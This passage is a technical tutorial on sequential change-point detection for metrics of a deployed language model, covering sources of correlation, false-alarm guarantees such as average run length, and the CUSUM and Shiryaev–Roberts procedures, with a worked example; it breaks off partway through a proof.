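# Sequential change-point detection for deployed AI models when the metrics are correlated

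## What is monitored, and why its measurements are dependent

Change-point detection is the statistical problem of finding when the distribution of a series of measurements changes. It is used in factory quality control, intrusion detection, website tracking and medical diagnosis. For a deployed AI model, the operator computes the measurements from the model's outputs and uses them to notice quickly when the model, or something around it, starts to behave differently. The usual proofs of the classical methods' false-alarm guarantees assume that the measurements are independent. Measurements from a language model's logs are not, mainly because messages in the same conversation are related, people ask again after a refusal, and usage varies with the time of day.

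Consider a company that runs a customer assistant on a language model and receives about 2,000 requests an hour. Its software computes 40 metrics every hour, where a metric is one number that the operator computes repeatedly from the model's outputs. Thirty come from the logs: the refusal rate, the mean answer length, the share of answers with an error flag, the response time, and the same quantities for particular languages and products. The other ten are average scores from a judge model, a second language model that grades a sample of the answers for qualities such as accuracy and tone. That makes 960 numbers a day and about 350,000 a year. The company has also estimated the baseline, which is the behaviour of the metrics before any change, from a reference period of normal operation. The baseline refusal rate averages 4%.

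### What counts as a change

A retrospective analyst with all 4,344 hours of data from January to June can test each hour as a possible change-point (the unknown time of a shift), compare the data before and after it, and conclude that the refusal rate most likely shifted on 12 March. A sequential monitor has to output a decision every hour, using only the data so far. Waiting improves the evidence but lengthens the detection delay, which is the time from the change-point to the alarm. Reacting early leads to false alarms, and a monitor that runs every hour has 8,760 chances a year to raise one.

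Most of the theory deals with abrupt shifts, such as a refusal rate that averages 4% until a new system prompt goes live at 14:00 and 6% afterwards. Drift is a gradual change with no single starting time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one platform that hosts thousands of models. Over the year, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens (word fragments) to fewer than one hundred, and the models that had dominated the traffic gave way to others. A length metric for the whole platform could therefore have drifted a long way without a change in any one model. A single bad hour followed by a return to normal is an anomaly rather than a shift or drift.

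The source of a change matters as much as its shape. Providers sometimes break their own models, but metrics can also shift because of changes in the users, the tools, or the documents that a retrieval system feeds into the prompt. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) broke down one of Alibaba's production workloads by client and found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The large clients behaved steadily in most respects except volume, and their changing volumes moved the averages. Suppose a model serves two clients and refuses 2% of the first client's requests and 10% of the second's. If the second client's share of traffic grows from 10% to 30%, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, even though the model hasn't changed.

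Replacing the judge can also move judge scores, even when the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade student essays, compared five pairs of judge versions and found that grading severity shifted in all five. An alarm on a judge score is therefore at first only evidence that the distribution of scores moved. Repeating a fixed set of test prompts rules out changes in user inputs as the cause.

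### Correlation over time and between metrics

It helps to standardise each metric, so that its baseline mean is 0 and its baseline variance is 1. Serial correlation is correlation between values of the same metric at different times. A simple model for the refusal rate is

Xₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + noise,

in which half of any excess carries over to the next hour and fresh noise makes up the rest. The correlation between neighbouring hours is then 0.5, between hours two apart 0.25, and between hours three apart 0.125.

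The variance of a long sum of such data is roughly the number of values times the long-run variance, which is the variance of one observation plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later ones. Here the long-run variance is 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3. If the 24 values of a day were independent, their sum would have variance 24 and standard deviation 4.9. With the carry-over, the variance is 68 and the standard deviation 8.2. The variance is a little below 24 × 3 because the day's end cuts off some of the covariances. If the values are normally distributed, a daily sum of 10 or more occurs about one day in nine, compared with about one day in 48 under independence.

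Cross-metric correlation links different metrics, either at the same time or at a lag. Some of it comes from how the metrics are calculated. If every refusal is 40 words long and every other answer is 400, a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 10% lowers the mean answer length from 382 words to 364, even though ordinary answers are no shorter. Other correlations are lagged. If a search tool breaks at 14:00, for example, error flags might rise at once and complaints an hour later. Modest positive correlations can make the average of many metrics much more variable. The average of 40 standardised metrics has standard deviation 0.16 if they are independent, but 0.56 if every pair has correlation 0.3.

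The history, or filtration, is everything observed on all 40 metrics up to a given time. Suppose the refusal rate is 2 standard deviations above baseline at 14:00, and its expected value at 15:00 given only its own past is 1 rather than 0. If the refusal rate also picks up 0.3 times the previous hour's standardised error-flag rate, and that rate was also 2, then the expected value given the whole history is 1.6. Conditioning on one metric's past can therefore give a different answer from conditioning on the whole history, so any guarantee has to be stated for one or the other.

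### Xie's formulation

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Georgia Tech statistician Yao Xie (2026) writes each completed interaction as Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), where Pₜ is the prompt with its context, Rₜ is the response, and Uₜ is any feedback from a user, a tool or the environment. The history Fₜ contains all interactions up to t. The prompt may depend on that history, as when a user rephrases a question after a poor answer. The response follows a conditional distribution Qₜ given the prompt and the history. Qₜ describes the behavior of the whole deployed system, including the model, the way it samples words and the retrieval system.

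The operator computes a score Sₜ from each interaction, as a function of Xₜ and the earlier history. The score might be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, or it might be a judge's grade. A detection statistic Wₜ summarises the scores so far, and the alarm goes off the first time Wₜ exceeds a threshold b. In the textbook version, the scores follow one distribution, F₀, before the change-point and another, F₁, after it. Xie considers a different version more relevant to language models, in which the conditional distribution of the score given the past changes.

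The two versions can differ on whether a change has occurred. For example, if the refusal rate's carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the noise shrinks to keep the variance at 1, a histogram of the hourly values looks the same before and after. But the conditional distribution has changed a great deal, and the long-run variance has risen from 3 to 19. The reverse case is more common. The forecast for the next hour varies through the day while the rule that produces it stays the same, which is not a change in Xie's version.

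Xie's article is an invited discussion piece, with no data and no new detection procedure. It counts time in interactions, while the running example uses hours. Its setup is easy to adapt to the example by replacing the single score with the vector of 40 hourly metrics, but the unit of time affects how much each source of dependence matters.

### Where the dependence comes from

**Several turns in one conversation.** A language model conditions each answer on the conversation so far, and the user then replies to that answer, so neighbouring turns tend to be correlated. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured this correlation for 66 metrics over 202 conversations. It ranged from 0.057, for the distance in meaning between successive turns, to 0.928, for running totals; measures of vocabulary and sentence structure were near 0.5. Schessl converts these correlations into an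 effective sample size, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring turns. With ρ = 0.8, a conversation of 200 turns has an effective sample size of about 22. Only five people, all German speakers, supplied the conversations, so the values may not hold for other users, though the mechanism surely does. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), each conversation had only three answers, but most standard errors still grew when the analysis treated those answers as dependent.

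A related measure is the intraclass correlation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question a model's answers, defines it as the share of variation that comes from differences between conversations. If it is 0.3 and each conversation has three answers, the variance of an average is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times what it would be if the answers were independent, so 3,000 answers give the same precision as 1,875 independent ones.

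For hourly metrics, most of the correlation between turns of the same conversation stays within the hour. In one reasoning-model workload, Xiang and colleagues found that multi-turn conversations averaged 3.5 turns, usually about 100 seconds apart, so such a conversation ends within four or five minutes. This correlation makes the hourly refusal rate noisier but does little to make one hour's rate depend on the previous hour's, except through the few conversations with very long gaps. It fully affects a monitor that scores every interaction as it arrives.

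**Retries.** A refused user may send the same request again, and the retry is more likely to be refused than a fresh request. Suppose the model refuses 5% of fresh requests and 60% of retries, and users retry half of all refused requests, including refused retries. The overall refusal rate settles at 6.9%. If some retries arrive in the next hour, a high refusal rate in one hour raises the rate in the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied the logs of 15 deployed models to find out whether refusals drive users away. For one GPT-3.5 deployment, the estimate suggested more engagement after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried, though the interval around the estimate includes zero. Kireyev also found that treating one user's conversations as independent understates the standard errors. This shows that the conversations are dependent, but how much of that dependence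 carries over from one hour to the next is still unsettled.

The traffic data on daily and weekly cycles are good. Nixon and colleagues found both cycles throughout their year of logs, with traffic highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). Xiang and colleagues found that the mean answer length can differ by a factor of up to 1.46 between parts of the same day. However, the daily cycle seems to appear only in a large pool of traffic. In four traces from services that host many models, *Prism* (2025) found almost no correlation between a model's request rate at a given hour and its rate at the same hour the next day.

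Strictly, a regular cycle is a changing mean rather than a correlation, and an operator who knows its shape can subtract it. If the analysis ignores the time of day, the cycle appears as serial correlation. If a smooth 24-hour wave makes up half of a metric's variance and independent noise makes up the rest, measurements one hour apart have a correlation of 0.48, and measurements 12 hours apart have a correlation of −0.5.

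It is much less certain that the quality of the model's answers also follows a daily or weekly cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute 20% of the variance of the ten-answer averages to cycles, and suspect that providers economise on computation when their servers are busy. The evidence looks weak. They tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level, so four or five should pass by chance, and six did. Their figures also imply that the averages have a variance of about 0.0069, but ten independent answers with the reported spread would give 0.0068 without any cycle, which leaves almost nothing for a cycle to explain. For the company with 40 metrics, the cycle in who asks and what they ask is therefore better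 documented than any cycle in answer quality.

**Persistent memory.** When an assistant stores notes between conversations, earlier conversations can affect later ones for as long as the notes last. The evidence comes from simulation. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates five agents that question one another about 50 facts, ten of which change over time. Agents that kept their first answers soon settled into a fixed pattern of behaviour, but agents that could overwrite old memories never did, and for them, alarm limits set from an early calibration period produced repeated false alarms. Agents that learn from one another differ considerably from a customer assistant with notes about its users, and how strongly such notes would correlate hourly metrics remains a guess.

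**Caches.** Serving systems save the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another request starts with the same text. In the logs of Nixon and colleagues, most requests reused either almost none of their prompt or almost all of it, and 99% of the reuse came within 15 minutes of the previous request. Reuse shortens the wait for the first word, so response times depend on what users asked in the previous few minutes. This kind of cache should not change the answers. A cache that stores whole answers could, in principle, also affect the refusal rate. If one stored refusal goes out 100 times among 2,000 requests, a single random draw accounts for five percentage points of that rate.

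**Overlapping averaging windows.** Dashboards often smooth an hourly metric by showing the average of its last 24 values. Two neighbouring averages share 23 of those values, so even if the hourly values are independent, the averages have a correlation of 23/24, or about 0.96, and their long-run variance is 24 times their ordinary variance. Schessl measured a correlation of 0.910 with windows of 20 turns. This source of dependence is the easiest to remove, because the operator can feed the monitor the hourly values and keep the smoothed curve for people to look at.

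**One judge for several metrics.** The ten judge scores in the example come from one model reading the same answers, perhaps in a single call. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) had judge models grade answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in one pass, and the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. A possible contributor, described in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), is that a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same call, even when the response stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* looked for a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every criterion, and found no credible excess over human graders on matched grading schemes. Human graders also show the effect, so this finding does not mean the scores are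 independent.

Feuer and colleagues measured the 0.93 correlation across different models, and a good model tends to be good on every criterion. One model's hourly scores on those criteria might be much less correlated, and that is the correlation that matters for monitoring. Still, it seems safe to expect that a new judge version can move all ten scores in the same hour.

### A stable mean that moves from hour to hour

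The refusal rate in the earlier example, which carries over half of each hour's excess, averages out at its baseline over a year, so its deviation from baseline has an overall (or marginal) mean of 0. Its conditional mean, the expected deviation for the next hour given the history, is half of the current deviation and therefore changes every hour. If the values are normally distributed, the metric is more than one standard deviation above baseline in about 16% of hours. In those hours, the best forecast for the next hour is more than half a standard deviation above baseline, even though nothing is wrong. Excursions above and below baseline cancel out in the long run, but an alarm can go off during any one of them.

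The same happens with a cycle. A refusal rate of 5% every afternoon and 3% every night has a constant daily average of 4%, and a monitor that compares each hour with 4% will measure an excess every afternoon. Tschisgale and Wulff tested their series for a trend and found none, but this neither supports nor contradicts the cycles they report, because a test for trend cannot distinguish a constant mean from one that cycles around a constant value.

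The distinction matters because detection methods accumulate evidence. Some add up departures from the baseline mean. When the refusal rate is at 2, the expected excess over the following hours is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the sum is expected to increase by another 2. Other methods multiply factors such as 1 + 0.2Xₜ, which averages exactly 1 in the baseline. If the hours are independent, the product of any number of these factors also has expected value 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor following a high hour has an expected value above 1. The expected product over two hours is then 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 1.02, and it keeps growing as the hours pass.

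Metrics can be dependent even when their conditional mean is constant. At 2,000 requests an hour, a refusal rate of 4% has a sampling error of about 0.44 percentage points; at 200 requests an hour, during the night, the error is 1.39 points. If the night's requests are otherwise like the day's, the expected rate is 4% at any hour and after any history, and only the size of the noise is predictable. Such a series has no serial correlation, and a method whose proof requires only a fixed conditional mean can handle it. The company can check whether its metrics meet this condition by testing whether recent values of any of the 40 metrics help to predict the next hour's values. A flat average over the reference period is not sufficient evidence.

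## What a false-alarm guarantee promises

Before the company sets a threshold, it has to decide how many false alarms it can accept and over what period. Let T be the hour of the first alarm, with T = ∞ if the alarm never goes off. The theory requires T to be a stopping time, meaning that the decision to raise an alarm at hour t depends only on the history up to hour t. For example, the first hour in which the refusal rate passes 6% is a stopping time, but the last hour before the rate starts to climb is not, because nobody can recognise it until later.

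### Three kinds of guarantee

Song's *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) compares three limits on false alarms. In the formulas, P∞ and E∞ are the probability and the expectation when nothing ever changes.

- An ARL bound: E∞[T] ≥ γ. The average run length (ARL), or expected time to the first false alarm, is at least γ, say 10,000 hours.
- A period bound: P∞(T ≤ H) ≤ α. The probability of a false alarm within H hours is at most α, say 5% within 720 hours.
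- A lifetime bound: P∞(T < ∞) ≤ α. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs.

The lifetime bound is the strictest. It implies the period bound for every period. It also implies the ARL bound for every γ, because a monitor with a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm has an infinite ARL. If the ARL is finite, a false alarm will eventually come with probability one. To see why, let p be the probability that no false alarm ever comes. For any number n, T exceeds n with probability at least p, so the ARL is at least np. If p were above zero, np would grow without limit as n increases, and the ARL could not be finite.

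Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend the lifetime bound where a false alarm is unacceptable and ARL where an occasional one is tolerable. The company might use the lifetime bound for an alarm that automatically withdraws the model, and ARL for one that prompts an engineer to look at a chart.

An ARL bound does little to limit the chance of a false alarm in any particular month. For example, a monitor could toss a coin, raise an alarm in the first hour if it lands heads, and otherwise wait until hour 19,999. Its ARL would be exactly 10,000 hours, but half of its users would get a false alarm in the first hour. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) therefore also requires that P∞(T ≤ n) be at most n/γ for every n. With γ = 10,000,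 this rules out the coin-tossing monitor because the chance of a false alarm in the first hour can be at most 0.01%.

An ARL bound does guarantee, according to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), that at least one window of time has a small chance of a false alarm. Suppose the ARL is at least 10,000 hours, and divide time into blocks of 720 hours. If the chance of a false alarm in every block, given none before it, were above 7.2%, the first alarm would come after fewer than 13.9 blocks on average, and the ARL would be below 10,000 hours. So at least one block has a chance of 7.2% or less, but it may not be the one the operator cares about.

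A stronger requirement limits the chance of a false alarm in every window. *Asymptotically optimal pointwise and minimax change-point detection for general stochastic models* (Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky, 2018) uses this criterion for data that may be dependent, but only for windows that start before a chosen time. If the chance is at most 7% in every 720-hour window, given no earlier alarm, the ARL is at least about 9,570 hours.

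All of these limits apply to a single alarm. An operator with a separate alarm for each of 40 metrics might instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged metrics that have not changed. The operator might also limit the error over patience, which scales the permitted error with the time spent monitoring.

### Measuring the delay

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every one of these bounds, so a guarantee also needs a measure of delay. The delay depends on when the change happens. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work in sequential analysis, explains that under an ARL bound no procedure has the smallest expected delay for every change-point at once. Theorists usually compare worst cases instead. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the two standard definitions, where ν is the first hour after the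 change:

- Lorden's delay is the largest value, over all ν and all histories before ν, of E[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | history before ν]. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero.
- Pollak's delay is the largest value, over all ν, of E[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

Lorden's measure of detection delay takes the worst case over both the change-point and the metrics' possible histories before it. Pollak's takes the worst case over the change-point only and averages over the histories that did not set off an alarm, so Lorden's delay is never smaller. Serial correlation makes the delay depend more on the history. If the refusal rate happens to be far below baseline just before a change, the correlation keeps it lower for the next few hours and hides part of the rise. Such a history can determine Lorden's delay, but it is one of many averaged in Pollak's.

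For independent observations and a large γ, the worst-case delay cannot be much shorter than (log γ)/I, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the baseline. If a normally distributed metric rises by half a standard deviation, I is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. With an ARL of 10,000 hours, the formula gives 9.2/0.125, or about 74 hours. Doubling the ARL to make false alarms rarer adds less than six hours. If sampling error is the only noise in the refusal rate, half a standard deviation is a rise from 4% to about 4.2%. Larger rises can be detected much sooner.

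The lifetime bound leads to longer delays, especially when the change comes late. Song describes a method that satisfies it by starting a new test every hour and giving each test a share of the total error probability. The shares can total at most 5%, so tests that start late get tiny shares and need very strong evidence. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, find that the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the change-point ν. Under the rough formula (log 20 + log ν)/I for a 5% bound, detecting the same half-standard-deviation shift takes about 97 hours if it comes after one year and 115 if it comes after ten. In their setting the *expected* delay is infinite, because the new distribution is also a permissible baseline and the alarm may never come, so they state delays that hold with high probability instead.

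### From an average to a probability

An ARL of 10,000 hours sounds like more than a year without false alarms. Suppose that every hour without an alarm has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one. The run length then has a geometric distribution, and the chance of a false alarm within n hours is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/10,000).

This gives about 7% for 30 days and 58% for a year. Half of all runs end within 6,930 hours, well before the mean.

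*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) explains why run lengths are often close to geometric. A detection statistic such as CUSUM keeps falling back to low values, which breaks its path into cycles that are almost independent. Each cycle has a small chance of reaching the threshold, so the number of cycles before a false alarm is roughly geometric. The approximation improves as the threshold rises. A geometric distribution with a large mean has a standard deviation nearly equal to that mean. In simulations with independent data and 100,000 runs per setting, one CUSUM monitor had a mean run length of 397.2 and a standard deviation of 396.8.

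Dependence may make the ARL very different from what the independent theory predicts, but the shape of the run-length distribution could stay about the same if the dependence fades quickly. When half of each excess carries over to the next hour, only 3% is left after five hours, so cycles that are days apart are still almost independent. The main problem is dependence that lasts for weeks or months.

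Suppose one deployment in ten has unusually bursty traffic and an ARL of 100 hours, while the other nine have an ARL of 11,100. The overall ARL is still 10,000 hours, but the chance of a false alarm is 16% rather than 7% in the first 30 days, and 2.3% rather than 0.24% in the first day. If the operator of a bursty deployment restarts the monitor after each alarm, the monitor will raise about seven false alarms in 30 days. A single deployment that moves between calm and bursty spells could have a year without false alarms and then about seven in a month, so its mean run length would not describe either period well. Restarting straight after an alarm can make false alarms cluster more, because the metric is probably still above its baseline.

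An excess of early false alarms can be hard to recognise in real data. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a monitor with an ARL of about 180 measurements to heart-attack patients. The geometric approximation predicts a false alarm within 60 measurements for 28% of patients, but 39% of the survivors had an alarm. With a stricter threshold, the approximation predicts 5%, but 23% had an alarm. The paper attributes the difference to real changes that also occur in survivors' potassium levels. This is plausible, but a run-length distribution with too many early false alarms would produce the same discrepancy.

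### Mei's objection to ARL

In 2008 Yajun Mei argued that ARL can be an uninformative criterion. Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series*, summarise the objection as one about dependent observations. Mei's main case was a mixture, in which one of several possible baselines is picked at random at the start and the data follow it from then on. The observations are dependent because they share an unknown baseline. Mei showed that in this case a monitor can have an infinite ARL even though it detects changes with a finite delay.

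Suppose the monitor's ARL depends on each deployment's baseline: it is 200 hours for half of all deployments, 400 hours for a quarter, 800 hours for an eighth, and so on. Each group contributes 100 hours to the overall average, and there are infinitely many groups, so the overall ARL is infinite. The monitor therefore satisfies the ARL bound for every γ. Yet if run lengths are geometric within each group, about 80% of deployments have a false alarm in their first 30 days, and every deployment has one eventually.

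One published response, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), agreed with Mei. It argued that because detection is local, the limit on false alarms should be too, and proposed limiting probabilities instead of a mean.

There are two good arguments for keeping ARL. First, if run lengths are close to geometric, their mean determines the probability of any run length, which is why Pollak and Tartakovsky had called ARL "an exhaustive performance metric" a year earlier. Second, ARL doesn't have to be averaged over baselines. Saha and Ramdas define it as the smallest value over all permissible baselines, which is 200 hours in the example and gives the operator fair warning.

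The second reply addresses Mei's mixture, but not a single baseline under which false alarms come early or in clusters. In that case, the disagreement is about how long the dependence lasts compared with the ARL. Deployed models probably have some long-lasting dependence, since a few large clients can change the traffic for weeks. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by stating its target as the probability of a false alarm within 30 days. This may slow detection only slightly, as bounding the false-alarm probability over a fixed period did in a comparison, for independent data, that Gösmann and colleagues cite.

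### Exact and asymptotic guarantees

An exact, or finite-sample, guarantee holds at the threshold and sample size in use if its assumptions are true. An asymptotic guarantee holds only in a limit, for example as the threshold or the reference period grows.

Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky prove an exact bound on the probability of a false alarm. When there is no change, their detection statistic has an expected value of exactly n after n observations. By Doob's inequality, the probability that it reaches a threshold A within n observations is then at most n/A. With A = 10,000 and hourly observations, this bound is 7.2% for 30 days and 88% for a year. The observations do not have to be independent, but the proof uses the true conditional distribution of each observation given the history, which no operator of a language model knows.

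A much simpler monitor, which needs less knowledge, calculates a p-value every hour and raises an alarm if it is 1 in 10,000 or lower. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) adds up the hourly probabilities to show that, if each p-value is valid on its own, the chance of a false alarm within m hours is at most m/10,000, whatever the dependence between hours. The ARL is therefore at least 5,000.5 hours. If each p-value is also valid given the history, the chance of a false alarm in any hour is at most 1 in 10,000 regardless of what came before, and the ARL is at least 10,000 hours. Dependence can therefore roughly halve the guaranteed ARL, but cannot reduce it further. Because the monitor looks at only one hour at a time, it is slow to detect small shifts.

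Gösmann and colleagues guarantee that, for metrics correlated over time and with each other, the false-alarm probability over a fixed monitoring period approaches α as the reference period and the number of metrics grow. They warn that convergence in this kind of theory tends to be slow, and for smaller samples they add a bootstrap, which simulates the statistic's behaviour.

A test that shuffles the observations has an exact 5% error rate if every ordering of the data is equally likely, but the rate can be much higher when each value partly carries over to the next. Song applied one retrospectively to 1,000 simulated series of 120 values, each with a carry-over of 0.5 and no change, and it detected a change in 488 of them.

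### When the baseline is an estimate

An error in the company's estimate of its baseline affects every later hour in the same direction. A monitor that raises an alarm when an hourly value is more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean has an ARL of 10,000 hours if the hourly values are independent and normally distributed. An estimate of the standard deviation from 200 hours has a standard error of about 5%. If the estimate is 5% too low, the ARL falls to about 4,900, and if it is 5% too high, the ARL rises to about 21,200. The average of these two is about 13,000, which is higher than the ARL with a known baseline, even though an operator whose estimate is 5% too low gets twice as many false alarms.

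*Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found a similar pattern in a chart that monitors a variance. The ARL was about 3,450 with a known baseline and about 6,800 with an estimated one. The increase was partly due to the wider limits used to compensate for estimation, and partly due to very long runs that pulled up the mean. But smaller reference samples made very early false alarms more likely.

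Exact guarantees can fail in the same way. Suppose the company estimates the mean from 720 independent hours, and the estimate is one standard error, or 0.037, too low. The factor 1 + 0.2Xₜ then has an expected value of 1.0075 instead of 1. Over the next 30 days, the expected product of these factors is about 210 instead of 1. Most possible products are far smaller, but a proof that requires an expected value of at most 1 no longer applies. Serial correlation makes such errors larger. With a carry-over of 0.5, the long-run variance is 3, so the company needs about three times as many reference hours to estimate the mean equally well.

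Some methods account for error in the estimated baseline. Gösmann and colleagues include the length of the reference period in their analysis, so their limiting result accounts for this error, but a month of reference data may be too short for that result to be accurate. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average run length to false alarm for surveillance schemes*, study problems in which the unknown part of the baseline can be eliminated from the calculation. For example, differences between hourly values do not depend on the baseline mean. However, their approximations for the ARL assume independent observations.

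## How CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts work

CUSUM (cumulative sum) and Shiryaev–Roberts are the two classical procedures for detecting a change as data arrive. E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 for quality control. Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts independently developed the procedure named after them in the 1960s. Both procedures compare how well the data fit the baseline distribution with how well they fit a particular distribution assumed to hold after the change.

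### A maximum or a sum over starting times

Suppose that the hourly values of one metric are independent, with density f₀ before the change and f₁ afterwards, and that the operator knows both densities. The likelihood ratio for hour t is

Lₜ = f₁(Xₜ) / f₀(Xₜ).

The likelihood ratio Lₜ is above 1 when the observed value is more likely under the changed distribution than under the baseline. If the standardised refusal rate Xₜ is normally distributed and its mean rises from 0 to 0.5, then Lₜ = exp(0.5Xₜ − 0.125). An hourly rate at the baseline mean gives a ratio of 0.88, and a rate one standard deviation above it gives 1.45.

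To compare "the change came at hour s" with "nothing has changed", multiply the ratios from hour s to the present. The hours before s have the same density under both hypotheses, so they cancel out. The operator doesn't know s, which leaves one product for every possible starting time. CUSUM takes the largest product and Shiryaev–Roberts adds them all up:

Vₜ = max over s ≤ t of (Lₛ × Lₛ₊₁ × … × Lₜ)

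Rₜ = sum over s ≤ t of (Lₛ × Lₛ₊₁ × … × Lₜ).

For example, if the first three ratios are 1.5, 0.8 and 2, the products starting at hours 1, 2 and 3 are 2.4, 1.6 and 2. The CUSUM statistic is the largest product, 2.4, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is their sum, 6.

The monitor does not have to keep all these products. When a new hour arrives, Lₜ multiplies every existing product, and one new product, Lₜ alone, joins them. This gives the recursions

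Vₜ = max(1, Vₜ₋₁) × Lₜ and Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ,

with V₀ = R₀ = 0. Most software runs CUSUM on the logarithmic scale, where the recursion becomes

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log Lₜ), with W₀ = 0,

and the alarm goes off when Wₜ reaches a threshold b. For any positive b, this happens in the same hour as Vₜ reaches e^b. The floor at zero means that a long quiet period cannot build up a credit that later hides a change.

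Taking the maximum, as CUSUM does, amounts to plugging in the most likely change-point (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). The Shiryaev–Roberts sum has a Bayesian origin. Shiryaev assumed that a change that hasn't happened yet has the same small probability ρ of happening in the next hour, whichever hour that is, and calculated the odds that it had already happened. As ρ goes to zero, those odds divided by ρ approach Rₜ, so Shiryaev–Roberts gives every starting time the same weight.

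### The tabular CUSUM and a worked series

For a normally distributed metric that rises by δ standard deviations, log Lₜ = δ(Xₜ − δ/2). Dividing the CUSUM recursion by δ gives the tabular CUSUM, the usual form in quality control:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ ≥ h.

The reference value k equals δ/2, and the threshold h equals b/δ. If the hourly refusal rate averages 4% with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, and the operator wants to detect a rise of half a standard deviation, k is 0.11 points. Each hour, the monitor adds the refusal rate minus 4.11% to a running total, so hours below 4.11% reduce the total. To also catch decreases, the operator runs a second CUSUM on −Xₜ, which roughly halves the ARL unless the operator raises the thresholds.

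The invented series below has a change at hour 6. The monitor is set to detect a rise of one standard deviation, so k = 0.5. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives thresholds of h = 5.07 for CUSUM and 560 for Shiryaev–Roberts for an ARL of 1,000 hours.

| Hour | Xₜ | Xₜ − k | CUSUM Cₜ | Shiryaev–Roberts Rₜ |
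|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 63 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 129 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 118 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 481 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1,310 |

At hour 4, CUSUM adds −0.9 to 0.6, gets −0.3, and resets to 0. It climbs almost steadily from hour 6, and both procedures raise an alarm at hour 12. A rule that uses only one hour's value at a time would need a threshold of 3.09 for the same ARL, and no value in the series comes close. CUSUM also estimates the change-point as the hour after its last zero. Here the estimate is hour 6, which happens to be correct.

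### Why a threshold of b gives an ARL of at least e^b

The thresholds in the example come from numerical calculation, but a threshold can also be set without it. A simple proof that compares CUSUM with Shiryaev–Roberts shows that if CUSUM raises its alarm when Wₜ ≥ b, its ARL is at least e^b. For an ARL of 10,000 hours, b = log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 is enough.

1. Before any change, each likelihood ratio has expected value one given the history:

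   **E∞[Lₜ | history up to hour t − 1] = 1.** (★)

2. Once hour t − 1 is over, 1 + Rₜ₋₁ is a known number. By the recursion and (★), the expected value of Rₜ given the history is therefore (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic grows by one per hour on average.

3. Let T be the time of the CUSUM alarm. Pick any number of hours n, and stop the monitor at the alarm or at hour n, whichever comes first. Call the stopping hour M and the value of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic at that hour R*. Whether the monitor is still running in hour t depends only on the history up to hour t − 1, so every hour of running adds one to the expected value. Hence E∞[R*] = E∞[M].

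4. If the alarm came by hour n, then R* is at least e^b. The largest product has reached e^b, and a sum of nonnegative products is at least as large as its largest term. If the alarm did not come, R* is still at least 0. So E∞[R*] ≥ e^b × P∞(T ≤ n).

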